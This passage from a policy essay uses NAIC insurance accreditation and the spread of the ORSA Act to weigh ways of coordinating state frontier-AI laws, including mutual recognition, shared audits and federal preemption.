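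The NAIC fully reviews each state every five years. Like an insurer, the state starts by assessing itself, using a guide that lists the standards. NAIC lawyers check its statutes, and a team of experts, usually three to eight, spends three to five days at the department, reading examination files and interviewing staff. A committee of regulators from across the country then decides in private whether the state passes. The state updates its self-evaluation every year between full reviews. If it falls short, the committee can put it on probation or suspend or revoke its accreditation.

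Accreditation matters because states rely on each other's work. Suppose Pellworth is based in Ohio and sells policies in nine other states. Each of the nine can examine Pellworth itself, or it can accept Ohio's report if Ohio was accredited at the time of the examination. If Ohio lost its accreditation, Pellworth might have to undergo a second examination by another state. Ohio would pay no fine, but Pellworth would have good reason to complain to Ohio's legislators.

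In *Insurance Regulation*, Fogel (1993) told Congress that the NAIC intended this and expected insurers to lobby their home states to avoid the cost of repeated examinations. Fogel was a senior official at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress.

### New York loses its accreditation

New York and Florida were the first two states to receive accreditation, in December 1990. In March 1993 the NAIC suspended New York's accreditation because the state had not enacted several required laws or regulations. The main sanction, accredited states' refusal of most examination reports from unaccredited states, was due to start in January 1994. Fogel testified in June 1993, too early to show what New York's insurers lost.

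New York regained accreditation in September 2009, according to Insurance Journal (2009), more than sixteen years after the suspension. The gap suggests that a state with a large insurance market can resist the pressure for a long time. The committee reaccredited New York in 2024, according to NAIC (2024), and by January 2026 all fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands were accredited.

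### The spread of the ORSA Act

When the NAIC adopted the ORSA Model Act in September 2012, it expected every state to enact the requirements before 2015. Minnesota did so in 2014, but several others missed the date. Washington passed its version in 2015, Colorado in 2016 and North Carolina in 2017.

By 2015 the model had become part of the accreditation requirements, according to Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* (2015). The NAIC dates the standard to 2017, while NAMIC's *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* lists 1 January 2018 as the deadline for states to enact it. North Carolina's ORSA rules took effect on that day, and North Carolina General Assembly's *H383* (2017) says the act would let the state's insurance department keep its accreditation.

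Colorado stated in the title of its act that the changes were "necessary to maintain accreditation". The act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 16-029* (2016), adopts an ORSA law "in a form substantially similar to the NAIC model". It also gives the commissioner power to issue subpoenas and examine witnesses under oath when an insurer disobeys an order for information. Colorado had accidentally left this power out when it copied another model law in 2014, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2016 SB029 Amended* (2016).

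The timing supports the NAIC's view that the standard mattered, because these three states acted after the original target date and by the accreditation deadline. But these documents don't prove that accreditation changed any votes. A commissioner who wants a bill passed has reason to stress the penalty for rejecting it, and some states might have enacted the ORSA Act anyway.

### How much the state texts still vary

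The main duties are nearly identical across states. Colorado's act uses the model's premium thresholds, annual cycle and confidentiality rules. States differ more on the fine for filing late, which the model leaves them to set. The table compares Colorado's act with two bills from 2017. One is summarised in UNC School of Government's *NAIC Model/Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, and the other is New Mexico Legislature's *Senate Bill 105*, as introduced.

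| Text | Fine per day | Maximum | Days to reach maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Colorado act** | $200 | $25,000 | 125 |
| **North Carolina bill** | $100 | $1,000 | 10 |
| **New Mexico bill** | $1,000 | $100,000 | 100 |

New Mexico's proposed maximum penalty was 100 times North Carolina's, but both are small for a company large enough to have to file. New Mexico's $100,000 would be 0.02% of an insurer's $500 million annual premium.

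Some differences affect which companies a law covers and what a commissioner can do. Colorado's law covers an insurer that the state created, while New Mexico's bill excluded state bodies. The New Mexico bill also left out "hazardous financial condition" as a separate reason to override an exemption, though the commissioner could still have acted against an insurer that looked troubled.

States also disagree about who should be able to change the rules. Colorado kept the model's automatic adoption of each new Guidance Manual. The Kansas Legislature's *SB 76* instead refers to the manual "as in effect on January 1, 2017", so the 2026 revision would not apply in Kansas until legislators updated the date.

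### Who is writing the law?

Kansas's wording avoids an objection to Colorado's, which is that insurers must take account of any duty the NAIC adds to the manual even though Colorado's legislature never voted for it. Voters have no vote in the NAIC either, because it is an association and not part of any government. Indiana goes further than Colorado and incorporates the accreditation standards into its insurance law by reference. Its commissioner reports updates to legislators, as Beard (2022) did for that year's edition in *Report of Update to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners Financial Regulation*.

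Automatic updating seems a reasonable tradeoff for the ORSA, because the Act requires only a process "comparable to" the manual's, and legislators can replace the reference to the manual if they dislike a revision. Automatic updating would be harder to defend if a manual set large penalties or decided which companies the law covered.

Accreditation also puts pressure on legislators when they do vote, because rejecting a model law may hurt their state's insurers. In its brief for legislators, the NAIC replies that legislators, consumers and companies can all comment before a model becomes a standard, and that states then get two years to comply. Commenting gives legislators a real chance to object, but a legislature that disagrees with the final text still faces the same threat.

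In 2007, the NAIC was considering a standard based on its model law for winding up failed insurers, and critics objected that it was using this pressure for matters outside the programme's purpose. NOLHGA (2007), which represents the funds that protect life and health policyholders when an insurer fails, argued that the model was untested and was not directly about monitoring solvency. Douglas Hartz, a former Nebraska regulator who had helped develop the model, answered that it could help regulators detect trouble early enough to avoid a failure, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Accreditation Process Under Debate* (2007). The current standards call for a scheme like the model's, so the NAIC evidently went ahead in some form.

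#### A standard that lowered some states' rules

An earlier dispute shows what can happen when states resist. After a parent company drained money from its insurers in the 1980s, the NAIC tightened its model rule on dividends. Suppose Pellworth has $1 billion in surplus, broadly its capital, and earns $150 million in a year, none of it from selling investments. Under the old model, it could pay its parent up to $150 million without the commissioner's approval, because the limit was the greater of its annual income and 10% of its surplus. The new model used the lesser of the two, $100 million.

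In October 1991 the NAIC ruled that states had to adopt the stricter wording exactly. Insurers, regulators and legislators protested, and as of April 1993, 29 states did not comply, including 11 already accredited. The NAIC gave way and accepted eight alternatives. Fogel found that six states with the stricter rule then adopted or considered a looser one. A common minimum can therefore weaken the rules in states that had exceeded it.

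#### Similar laws, uneven supervision

Fogel's other main criticism was that "substantially similar" had no clear meaning. Every accredited state's laws differed from the model laws, and reviewers rarely recorded why the differences were acceptable. In seven of the ten states accredited in 1992, examinations did not generally follow the NAIC's handbook in areas crucial to monitoring solvency. The NAIC had also announced full accreditation for four states without revealing that each had to pass another full review within a year.

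The NAIC did not want the GAO to name states in its findings. It argued that publicity would embarrass the states and might make reviewers censor their own reports. Insurers make the same argument for keeping ORSA reports secret. The GAO answered that if an organisation presents a certificate to the public as proof of quality, the public should be able to find out what it is based on. That answer applies to ORSA reports too.

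These findings are more than thirty years old. The NAIC has since begun requiring that proposals identify a model law's essential elements, and it now reviews a state's analysis and examination work about a year before the full visit. Still, accreditation is better evidence that two states have similar laws than that their staff read ORSA reports equally well, because it is easier to compare statutes than to judge years of supervision during a visit.

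The timetable is also a serious weakness if the risk is changing quickly. The ORSA Act became a standard more than four years after its adoption. That delay was tolerable for insurers, whose main risks change slowly, and it gave states time to learn from early adopters. At the pace METR estimates, AI time horizons would double about thirteen times in the four years that a new standard normally takes.

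### Why the AI laws already look alike

New York largely copied California's AI law without any threat to its accreditation. It had a recent text to copy, and developers that operate nationwide prefer one set of duties to several. New York then tightened some of the filing rules, and Illinois added an audit requirement.

The lack of a central body has been an advantage so far. New York amended its law to match California's within six months of the California law's signing, and Illinois could add audits without asking other states. But nobody is responsible for keeping the texts aligned. If California lowered its computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations and New York did not, a new developer might have to report in California but not in New York.

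### What could do the work of accreditation

Mutual recognition is the closest equivalent. New York could accept a summary that Fennick had filed in California if California's rules met an agreed standard. If three states required quarterly summaries, Fennick would file four documents a year instead of twelve. If California's rules fell below the standard, Fennick would have to file separately again and might press California to improve them.

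The pressure would be weak, however, because sending the same summary to three offices costs almost nothing. Insurers care about accreditation because a second examination is expensive. For AI, audits are therefore the best candidate for creating similar pressure. If New York adopts its own audit requirement, as the proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require, it could accept an Illinois audit only if the auditor met shared standards for independence and access. Fennick would then have a financial reason to support those standards, because it could avoid paying for a second audit. The states would have to prevent Fennick from choosing the most lenient auditor, which is a reason to approve auditors jointly.

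Skilled reviewers are scarce, and three state offices should not compete to hire them. The states could instead pay for one team to read every developer's filings, as the NAIC pays its visiting experts, while each state enforces its own law. They would first need to loosen the limits on sharing filings, which are tightest in California.

Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states add to it. Every developer in the country would then take on the same basic duties at the same time, and a state like Illinois could still try something stricter. The disadvantage for developers is that they would have to follow the extra state rules too.

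### If Congress replaces the state laws

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would remove that disadvantage by making the national rule a maximum as well as a minimum. OpenAI proposed this in June 2026 under the name "reverse federalism". Congress would put the parts that the California, New York and Illinois laws share into federal law and stop states from regulating the same risks.

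Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that if preemption came first, developers could stop following state laws before the federal system worked. Congress can cancel state duties in one sentence, but the proposal also depends on tests for loss of control and AI-driven research that do not exist yet and that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to develop. The phrase limiting preemption, "the same frontier safety risks", could also lead to years of lawsuits unless Congress defined it precisely.

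Khan considers public transparency reports the easiest part to put into practice, because the states and the EU already provide templates. Congress could therefore avoid a gap by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement begins. California would keep requiring summaries until a federal office was ready to receive and read them, and Illinois would keep requiring audits until federal audits started.

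Preemption would make accreditation unnecessary for the duties it covered, since only one text would apply. But it would also remove a useful check. In insurance, a commissioner who thinks another state's examination was poor can conduct a new one. If a single federal agency misread Fennick's report, no state could demand its own.

The FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees in July 2026, would preempt many of these duties. Meanwhile, the states have continued with their own laws. California's is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
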